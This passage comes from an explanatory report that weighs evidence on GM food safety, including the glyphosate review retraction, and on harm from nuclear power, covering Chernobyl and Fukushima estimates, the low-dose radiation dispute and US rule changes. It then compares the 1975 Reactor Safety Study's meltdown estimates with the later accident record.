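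Each group had only 10 rats of each sex, and the strain often develops tumours in old age without treatment, so a handful of extra tumours could easily be chance. The journal's editor retracted the paper in November 2013 because its results were inconclusive, though he had found no evidence of fraud. Séralini's supporters considered this unfair, since many published papers are inconclusive. Séralini's team republished the study in 2014, with no new animals, in *Environmental Sciences Europe*, the journal that later printed the statement by Hilbeck and colleagues. The National Academies committee also judged the study inconclusive and said its statistical analysis was incorrect.

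Hilbeck and colleagues had taken calls by the EU and the French government for research on long-term effects as a sign that the question was still open. The EU then paid for a larger study of the same maize, in which Pablo Steinberg and colleagues fed NK603 to rats for up to two years. They reported in 2019 that they had found no adverse effects. This is probably the best answer to Séralini's result, and it also answers part of the critics' complaint that nobody follows up worrying findings.

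### Industry influence on GM research

Companies that sell GM crops do much of the safety research on them, partly because regulators usually make the applicant responsible for testing. Hilbeck and colleagues cite a review which found that about as many research groups had raised serious concerns about GM crops as had found them safe. According to the review, companies or their associates had done most of the studies that found them safe. ENSSER also cites a 2011 analysis of 94 papers, in which Diels and colleagues found that papers with industry-employed authors were more likely to favour GM products, but that industry funding alone made no clear difference.

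This pattern could mean that companies bias or bury results. It could also arise from honest testing, because companies drop products that do badly in early tests and run full trials on the rest. The published results alone can't distinguish these explanations, so evidence that companies don't control, such as the disease statistics and the EU-funded rat trial, is particularly valuable.

Antoniou and Robinson also complain that companies keep safety data secret and restrict outside researchers' access to seeds. The committee ran into a version of this problem when it described the safety tests on a new herbicide mixture for GM crops, noting that it hadn't seen the company's actual data.

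Scientists' opinions may also vary with their funding. Hilbeck and colleagues describe a survey of 62 life scientists in which those funded by industry or trained in molecular biology were more positive about GM crops, while ecologists and publicly funded scientists were more cautious. The survey covered environmental risks, so its results don't necessarily conflict with Pew's finding that scientists in business were no more likely than those at universities to call GM food safe.

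The critics aren't all disinterested either. Several people who co-wrote the Hilbeck statement worked for campaigning organisations, and one, Nicolas Defarge, also co-wrote the Séralini study that the statement cites. Antoniou co-wrote the statement too. Some of the critical papers therefore come from the same small group of people and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

### Developments since 2016

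More recent reviews have mostly supported the committee's conclusion. Bekele-Alemu, Dessalegn-Hora and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking progress*, reject the claim that GM food is unsafe. They cite a review of 28 years of GM food and feed that found no recorded harm, and a count of more than 3,000 studies and 284 institutions that have assessed GM crops. Such totals call for caution because critics have shown that similar lists include studies that don't test food safety, such as studies of milk yield. The lack of recorded harm is also less reassuring where monitoring is poor, as it was for allergies when the committee looked.

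The EU, long one of the strictest regulators of GM crops, has moved to relax its rules for some plants made with "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt these plants from most GM rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide would not qualify. These two traits have the most health evidence behind them, so the 2016 finding doesn't directly show that the exempted plants are safe. The case for exempting them is that their genetic changes resemble those from ordinary breeding.

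The development that looks worst for the scientific consensus is the retraction of a review of glyphosate's safety. In the review, published in 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people at typical exposures. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted it in late 2025. Monsanto, which developed the glyphosate herbicide Roundup and sold seeds for crops that survive it, had used the review in its defence for years.

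The editor, Martin van den Berg, cited "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence and the integrity of the cancer studies they presented, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, quotes the retraction notice's further findings that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term research available at the time. Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar, adds from the notice that it was unclear which parts Monsanto employees had written and that the named authors may have received undisclosed payment.

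Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, some of whom work for companies or consultancies, argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction. The problem may go beyond one paper. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, which obtained a memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the memo, Monsanto had also ghostwritten an influential 2013 paper, and the agency kept relying on it after finding out.

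In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while European, Canadian and US regulators judged a cancer risk unlikely. They disagreed partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. The National Academies committee reported this disagreement without resolving it. It also quoted a 2012 review that found no consistent link between glyphosate and cancer in people. Monsanto funded the review, as its authors disclosed.

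The dispute over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer continues. Gillam (2026) reported in September, in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*, that US officials were widening their review of the chemical. In November a US government health institute published three documents on it. The blogger Health Nerd (2026) argues in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the documents contain no new data and show little sign of a link to cancer. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

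The retraction removes one reassuring summary of the evidence on glyphosate, but it doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. Anyone who relied on the summary now has to check whether their conclusions hold without it. The retraction shows that the critics' suspicions about industry were sometimes justified, and that a company can make support for its product look more independent than it is.

The effect on GM food is narrower because the retracted review was about glyphosate, a weedkiller farmers also use on conventional crops, and not about genetic engineering. The review has no bearing on whether the Bt protein in maize is safe to eat. It matters more for herbicide-resistant soybeans, because those sprayed with glyphosate contain more of the chemical than conventional soybeans. Whether that makes them riskier to eat depends on how much glyphosate people consume and its effects at that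 dose.

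## Nuclear power: official assessments of the harm from accidents and normal operation

Researchers who test GM food are looking for a harm that may not exist, whereas high doses of radiation are known to cause cancer, and doctors can name some of the people killed by nuclear accidents. But researchers can't directly count the deaths from small doses spread over millions of people.

The main official assessor is the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), whose members are scientists nominated by governments. The World Health Organization (WHO) has made its own assessments, and the two broadly agree about the harm observed so far.

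### Observed harm from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and released radioactive material for about ten days. According to UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2008), 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness caused by a very high dose of radiation. Of these, 28 died within four months. Two other workers died of injuries unrelated to radiation. Another 19 of the 134 had died by 2006, mostly from causes with no clear link to radiation.

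The Chernobyl accident's largest effect on the public was thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. Doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most affected Russian regions reported 6,848 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2005 among people who were under 18 in 1986. Fifteen of these cases had been fatal by 2005.

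The timing is strong evidence that radiation caused many of these cancers. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so children born after 1986 had little exposure to it, and in Belarus their thyroid cancer rate did not rise. But mass screening also found tumours that doctors would otherwise have missed or found later. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of data on thyroid cancer* (2017) counted about 19,000 cases by 2015 and attributed roughly a quarter of them to radiation, with a range from 7% to 50%.

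UNSCEAR also found signs of extra leukaemia and cataracts among the more heavily exposed of the 530,000 workers who cleaned up after the accident. It found "no persuasive evidence of any other health effect in the general population" that it could attribute to radiation. But it also judged that most people's doses were too low for studies to detect any increase in cancer, so this finding does not rule one out. Baverstock and Williams argue that the focus on thyroid cancer has diverted attention from other possible effects.

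Some of the harm from the Chernobyl accident was unrelated to radiation dose. The authorities evacuated 115,000 people in 1986 and later resettled another 220,000. Depression and anxiety were more common among exposed people than in comparison groups, though researchers couldn't separate the effects of fear of radiation from those of the Soviet Union's collapse.

### Why projections of Chernobyl deaths differ

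The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, made the best-known projection, of 4,000 deaths. This total combines 47 emergency workers and nine children who had already died with 3,940 predicted cancer deaths (Nuclear Engineering International). It covers only about 590,000 people: recovery workers from 1986–1987, evacuees, and residents of the most contaminated areas. The Forum expected perhaps 100,000 people in these groups to die of cancer from other causes.

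WHO's 2006 report estimated that Chernobyl would cause up to 9,000 cancer deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* (2006). This estimate also counted people in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. A study by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006), in the *International Journal of Cancer*, covered almost all of Europe.

Two higher projections came from critics of the official figures. The TORCH report (2006), commissioned by the Greens in the European Parliament, estimated deaths worldwide. Greenpeace (2006) extrapolated from Belarusian cancer statistics instead of multiplying doses by a risk factor.

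| Projection | Who it covers | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | 590,000 most exposed people | 4,000 |
| WHO | Residents of contaminated areas as well | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | About 570 million Europeans, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700–38,000) |
| TORCH | The world | 30,000–60,000 |
| Greenpeace | Belarus and other affected countries | 93,000 |

The first three projections differ mainly in how many people they include. All three are based on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries some risk, so including more people raises the projected number of deaths. TORCH also used a higher total dose and, for its upper figure, twice the usual risk per unit of dose. UNSCEAR considers the early dose estimates generally too high, because they rested on cautious assumptions.

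Greenpeace's number is harder to defend because cancer statistics can also rise when doctors diagnose more cases or people smoke more, and UNSCEAR found no increase in cancers other than thyroid cancer that it could attribute to the fallout. Greenpeace also published a figure of about 200,000 extra deaths from all causes in the three countries. That figure is based on death rates and has the same weakness.

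UNSCEAR itself refuses to project a number of deaths from low doses, because it considers the uncertainties unacceptable.

### A worked example, with and without a threshold

Scientists measure radiation dose to the body in sieverts (Sv). A person receives about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert (2.4 mSv) a year from natural sources, and a CT scan typically gives about 10 mSv. The collective dose, measured in person-sieverts, is the number of people multiplied by their average dose. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) put the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert, as a prudent assumption for planning.

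The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe lower limit. The expected number of deaths is the collective dose in person-sieverts multiplied by 5%. For the 500 million people in the more distant European countries, UNSCEAR estimates a collective dose of 130,000 person-sieverts up to 2005, which gives 130,000 × 0.05 = 6,500 expected deaths. The average dose in this group was only 0.3 mSv over 20 years, about as much as people receive from natural sources in six or seven weeks.

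If there is a threshold, only the dose above it adds to the risk. The table applies two possible thresholds to UNSCEAR's figures, assuming that everyone in a group received the average dose.

| Group | Average dose | Deaths, no threshold | Deaths, 10 mSv threshold | Deaths, 100 mSv threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530,000 recovery workers | 117 mSv | 3,060 | 2,840 | 450 |
| 115,000 evacuees | 31 mSv | 180 | 120 | 0 |
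| 98 million people in Belarus, Ukraine and parts of Russia | 1.3 mSv | 6,250 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 million people elsewhere in Europe | 0.3 mSv | 6,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | about 16,000 | about 3,000 | 450 |

For the recovery workers with a 100 mSv threshold, for example, the calculation is 530,000 × (0.117 − 0.100) × 0.05 ≈ 450.

The death counts in the threshold columns are too low, because some people received far more than their group's average dose. About 150,000 residents of contaminated areas received over 50 mSv, and counting them individually would add at least 300 deaths with the 10 mSv threshold. The total of 16,000 matches the estimate by Cardis and colleagues partly by luck, since they modelled cancer types and ages separately. About 80% of the deaths in the no-threshold column come from groups whose average dose was below 2 mSv, where nobody can check the prediction.

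### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, said that no harm to residents' health had been documented that could be directly attributed to radiation from the accident (UN Information Service, 2021). UNSCEAR also thought future effects such as cancer were unlikely to be discernible.

WHO's 2013 assessment was somewhat more pessimistic. WHO estimated that the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer could rise from about 0.75% to 1.25% for girls exposed as infants in the most affected area. It made cautious assumptions when dose data were still poor. Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes that UNSCEAR's later report reached less uncertain conclusions on many points because it had more information.

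Screening of Fukushima's children has since found hundreds of thyroid cancers. UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* (2020) attributes the apparent increase to very sensitive ultrasound equipment, not radiation. Critics disagree, including Kataoka, who calls UNSCEAR's conclusion a "unilateral assessment" in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, written for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group.

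The Fukushima evacuation did much more measurable harm than the radiation. Japanese authorities have attributed about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the disaster's indirect effects, many of them among old people moved out of hospitals and care homes. They have attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker who had lung cancer. Nuclear power's safety record is much worse if the evacuation deaths are counted against it.

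### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, compares the safety of nuclear power and coal by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) rather than total deaths, because the two have produced different amounts of electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
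| Solar | 0.02 |

For coal and gas, Ritchie uses estimates that Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson published in *The Lancet* in 2007. Nearly all the deaths in those estimates come from air pollution in normal operation. The wind and solar figures come mainly from records of accidents. For nuclear power, Ritchie adds about 430 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,300 from Fukushima, including the evacuation deaths, and divides the total by the roughly 97,000 TWh that reactors had generated by 2021.

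The coal and Chernobyl figures are calculated inconsistently. The coal figure is a projection from models in which even small amounts of pollution do a little harm, to victims nobody could identify individually, but the Chernobyl figure leaves out most of the deaths that the same reasoning would predict from radiation. With 16,000 Chernobyl deaths, nuclear power's rate would be (16,000 + 2,300) ÷ 97,000 ≈ 0.19 deaths per TWh. With Greenpeace's 93,000, it would be about 1.

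Nuclear power is far safer than coal, and safer than gas, on every projection in the table above. Its ranking against wind and solar is much less certain. The differences among the three are too small to matter much when the alternative is coal, but they matter if a country is choosing among low-carbon sources.

Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that nuclear power causes about 0.07 deaths per TWh, mostly from routine emissions and accidents at work. However, Peter Kaatsch and colleagues (2008) found 37 cases of leukaemia among children under five living within 5 km of German nuclear plants between 1980 and 2003, when about 17 were expected. The plants' emissions seem far too small to explain the excess, and a review in Britain found no clear increase near nuclear power plants there. The cause could be chance or something else about these places, but the German result is a reason to treat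 the estimate of routine risk as uncertain.

### The EU's review

In 2021 the European Commission had to decide whether nuclear power belonged in its taxonomy, a list of investments that qualify as environmentally sustainable. An activity on the list must "do no significant harm" to other environmental goals. The Commission asked its research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), to assess whether nuclear power met that condition.

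The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed nuclear power from uranium mining to waste disposal. It found no scientific evidence that nuclear power did more harm to health or the environment than other electricity sources already on the EU's list of sustainable investments. It also judged deep underground disposal to be an appropriate and safe way to deal with the most dangerous waste.

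Two expert groups checked the review. The radiation experts who advise the Commission under the Euratom Treaty largely endorsed it. The Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER) agreed with many of the findings but pointed out that doing no more harm than other technologies is a different test from doing no significant harm. It also objected that the JRC relied on regulations working as intended, a particular problem for uranium mining outside Europe.

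The Commission added nuclear power to the list in 2022, subject to conditions. SCHEER's first objection doesn't undermine the JRC's comparison, but the comparison can't show that the harm is insignificant.

### The dispute over low doses

Scientists estimate the risk of low doses largely from studies of survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Among survivors, the extra cancer risk is roughly proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, any extra cancers are difficult to distinguish from those people would get anyway. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood). At 5% per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv would raise this to 20.05%, and a slight difference in smoking between the groups being compared could hide an increase that small or produce a similar one.

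The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line with radiation dose, starting from zero. Critics point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so small doses may do no harm. Some believe that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. Supporters of the model reply that repair sometimes fails, and that a single track of radiation through a cell might start a cancer. The risk per unit of dose could also be higher at low doses than the model implies.

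The largest direct test is the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), which David Richardson and colleagues updated in the *BMJ* in 2023. They followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States and compared their cancer death rates with the doses recorded on their radiation badges. About 28,000 of the workers had died of solid cancers. Most of the workers had received small doses spread over years, which is closer to what people near a nuclear plant might experience than the sudden exposure from a bomb.

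The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. For the radiation that most of these workers received, one gray is about the same as one sievert. The average dose was only about 0.02 gray, so the result implies that radiation caused about 1% of the solid-cancer deaths. When the analysis was limited to doses below 0.1 gray, the estimated risk per gray roughly doubled but was less certain.

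INWORKS had no direct records of smoking, which matters when the effect is so small. But if smoking were the explanation, leaving out lung cancer should have changed the result more than it did. The study makes a threshold as high as 100 mSv hard to believe. It can't show what happens at 1 mSv, where most of the projected deaths among the public from Chernobyl would occur.

### US regulation since 2025

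In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order claimed both lacked a "sound scientific basis". He told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

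The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule that kept the linear model. The agency found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it declined to set a dose below which it would treat the cancer risk as zero. It cited a 2020 analysis, *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies of Populations Exposed to Low-Dose, High-Energy Photon Radiation*, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. In 2021 the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model, partly because no authoritative scientific advisory body supported using hormesis as a basis for regulation.

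The NRC kept the model despite political pressure to drop it, which is evidence of strong scientific support for using it in regulation, where caution is useful. Scientists can accept it for that purpose without believing that it correctly predicts deaths from tiny doses. UNSCEAR, for example, refuses to project Chernobyl deaths but doesn't object to using the model to protect people.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The annual limits would stay at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, though the agency could allow higher doses in particular cases. Operators would not have to reduce a public dose already below 0.25 mSv a year, and they could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce one between 0.25 and 1 mSv (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure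 rules affect public health?*).

If the risk of fatal cancer rises by 5 percentage points per sievert, a dose of 0.25 mSv a year for 70 years would add about 0.09 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk, or roughly one death per 1,100 people. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 0.03 mSv a year, which over the same period would add about one death per 10,000 people. Few people would receive either dose for a lifetime.

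The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem, or $520,000 per person-sievert, as an example of a reasonable cost. Dividing by the 5% risk per sievert gives about $10 million for each death avoided. This calculation makes sense only if small doses do some harm, so the NRC still relies partly on the linear model, even though its proposal would remove ALARA.

Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that in practice people had pushed doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, doubted that public doses would stay as low as they are now without the rule. Richardson, who led INWORKS, objected to the existing worker limit of 50 mSv a year because, under the linear model, receiving that dose every year of a career would add about 20 percentage points to lifetime cancer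 risk. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20 mSv a year.

A group's position on the proposal doesn't reliably indicate its view of the science. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry's safety practices, welcomed the decision to keep the linear model but opposed dropping ALARA. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also supports keeping the model, according to McGuire. By contrast, an Idaho National Laboratory report recommended ending ALARA and raising the dose limits, as described in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

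The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, had already removed ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC took comments on its proposal until 31 August, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). It expected to finalise the rule "in the coming months", McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*.

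### What experts agree on and what they dispute

Experts broadly agree that nuclear power has so far done little harm relative to the electricity it has produced, and much less than coal. The effects of low radiation doses are disputed, but even the linear model puts nuclear power's harm far below coal's. In Pew's survey, 65% of AAAS members supported building more plants, but that recommendation depends on several other questions.

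Dropping ALARA is unlikely to make new US plants much cheaper, because a plant can cost more than $30 billion and the NRC expects its changes to save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year. Many specialists, like the JRC, favour burying nuclear waste deep underground, but nobody can observe how a repository performs over the many thousands of years for which the waste stays dangerous. Weapons proliferation is also a concern, because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it for bombs. Deaths per terawatt-hour don't include any effect on the chance of nuclear war.

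Nuclear power would have had to kill about 270,000 people by 2021 to match gas's rate of 2.8 deaths per TWh. No accident has come close to that toll on the official estimates, but two major accidents are too few to show how often one worse than Chernobyl might happen. Engineers have to estimate that from models of how reactors fail.

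## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: estimating a disaster that had not yet happened

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first full-scale attempt to build such a model. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They wanted to know how often a reactor's core, which holds the uranium fuel, would overheat and melt. US commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none of their cores had melted. The study is the nuclear case most like forecasting an AI catastrophe, because the experts had to estimate how often something would happen with almost no record of it.

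In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US nuclear power agency, relied on a poll of experts to estimate the chance at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

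*The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011) recounts that AEC officials later wanted something firmer, partly to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. They started Rasmussen's project in 1972, and the newly created NRC took it over in 1975.

### How the team calculated the chance of a meltdown

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which eventually melts without cooling. Plants therefore have several cooling systems, and a meltdown usually requires more than one of them to fail. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count, but it had records, many from other industries, of how often pumps, valves and power supplies broke down.

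An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. The analyst asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plant still has electricity and whether the emergency cooling works. Four questions give 2⁴ = 16 sequences. The analyst then deletes the impossible ones, such as those in which electric pumps run without electricity.

A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to its possible causes. If either of two faults would disable the system, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. For example, safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current to control them, so if each supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing the systems is about 2 in 1,000. If a system fails only when both faults occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

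One of the study's own sequences shows how the pieces fit together. A plant lost power from the grid about 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. The backup system that supplies water to carry away the heat then had a 0.00015 chance of failing. Operators could still cool the reactor another way if grid power returned within about an hour, and the chance that it didn't was 0.2. The result is

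0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year,

or about one such accident in 170,000 reactor-years.

The middle number is easy to get wrong. While the grid is working, the backup water system's chance of failing is 0.00004. It is almost four times as likely to fail in a power cut, because some of its pumps then depend on the plant's diesel generators. An analyst who overlooked this link would have arrived at 1 in 625,000. When failures share a cause, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can give an answer that is far too low.

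The team combined the sequences and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant one meltdown every 200 years. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from once in 4,000 to once in 100,000 reactor-years.

### The comparison with meteorites

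Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It gave a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people. This was the same as the chance that a meteorite would hit a US population centre and kill 1,000.

The comparison counted only people who would die within about a year of the accident. The summary gave separate figures for later cancers. An accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 cancers a year, most of them within a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000, 100 times that of the meteorite. The summary did say that it was comparing early deaths, but a reader who remembered only the meteorite would have thought reactors much safer than the study's own figures implied.

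### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so vigorously that Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly about its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others were new to the dispute.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make the estimate too high, but it had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which would make it too low. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis said in *Nuclear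 Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

Their best example was a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 10,000 cubed, or 10⁻¹². If the other two rods also failed in 1% of the cases where one did, the chance would be 10⁻⁶. The team didn't know which assumption was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and got 10⁻⁹.

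Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues preferred an NRC staff estimate that put the chance of the shutdown system failing when needed at four to five times the study's figure. That estimate was based on experience, including a test in Germany that had found a reactor's shutdown system out of order.

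The reviewers also questioned what the study had left out or dismissed. In March 1975, while the team was still working, a fire damaged electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team had considered fires a minor risk. It checked this judgment against the Browns Ferry fire and estimated that fires would cause a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years, adding about a fifth to the meltdown rate from other causes. The reviewers remained unconvinced that fires and earthquakes mattered so little. One of them, Frank von Hippel, went further than the rest and doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with much confidence, that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had yet proved.

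### January to March 1979

In 1975 the NRC praised the study as "soundly based and impressive". On 18 January 1979 it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, and its chairman sent the statement to Congress. The NRC also concluded that the study's estimate of overall risk was not reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still supported wider use of the study's method, but told its staff to send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis review.

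On 28 March, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The steam generators lost their normal supply of cooling water, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that disturbances requiring a shutdown, small leaks of coolant and human error were important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, the reviewers had complained that the NRC was giving these too little attention in its research and regulation.

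The accident helped the study's reputation, even though a meltdown had come much sooner than its estimate suggested. According to the NRC history, the accident "rescued" the study. People could see that the fault trees had identified the right kinds of problems, whatever they thought of the overall estimate.

Some in the industry thought Lewis's group had been too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with operating experience, cites an industry report that concluded the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the error bars were 13 times too small. The company wasn't neutral, because it had worked on the original study.

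### The estimate against the record

Five reactor cores at commercial power plants have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. This count leaves out partial melting in a few early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

The number of reactor-years is less certain. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a world total of 10,000–15,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 417 operating reactors in July 2026, and a fleet of about that size would have added almost 6,000 reactor-years since 2012. The average reactor is now 33 years old, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, so operating reactors account for about 14,000 reactor-years, and closed reactors add several thousand more. A total of 20,000 seems about right. For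 the US, 5,000 is a rough guess based on about 100 reactors running for most of the past four decades, plus the smaller fleet before that.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Accidents, US only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |

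So meltdowns have been three to five times as common as the study estimated. The highest of these rates, 1 in 4,000, is right at the edge of the study's uncertainty range. The estimate was respectable for one made before any such accident, and much better than the 1957 poll or the suggestion that the study was too pessimistic by a factor of 12.

The three Fukushima cores melted because one tsunami knocked out power across the site, so they aren't three independent tests of the estimate. If we count Fukushima once and assume the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents is still about 8%, and the chance of at least one in the US is about 22%. The estimate was probably too low, but three accidents are too few to show by how much.

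The study was also about US reactors cooled by ordinary water, and its team examined only two of them in detail. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different Soviet design and lacked the strong containment building that surrounds a US reactor. Fukushima's reactors were much closer to the American type, but Japan is more exposed to tsunamis. Rasmussen's team had dismissed tidal waves as a negligible risk for US plants because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves expected. The tsunami that hit Fukushima was larger than the plant was designed to withstand. Operators and regulators changed plants after each accident, so the average over 70 years may overstate the risk today.

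The study's estimates were much less accurate for severe accidents than for meltdowns in general. It put the chance of an accident causing about $1 billion of damage outside the plant at 1 in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, we would expect 0.02 such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, but Chernobyl and Fukushima each caused far more than $1 billion of damage, even allowing for inflation. The estimate looks too low by a factor of about 100, or 50 if we leave out Chernobyl because of its design. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* also concludes that billion-dollar nuclear accidents are about 100 times as frequent as risk analysts had estimated. At Three Mile Island, the containment held and the meltdown did little harm outside the plant, as the study had predicted for a typical meltdown.

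### What later assessments changed

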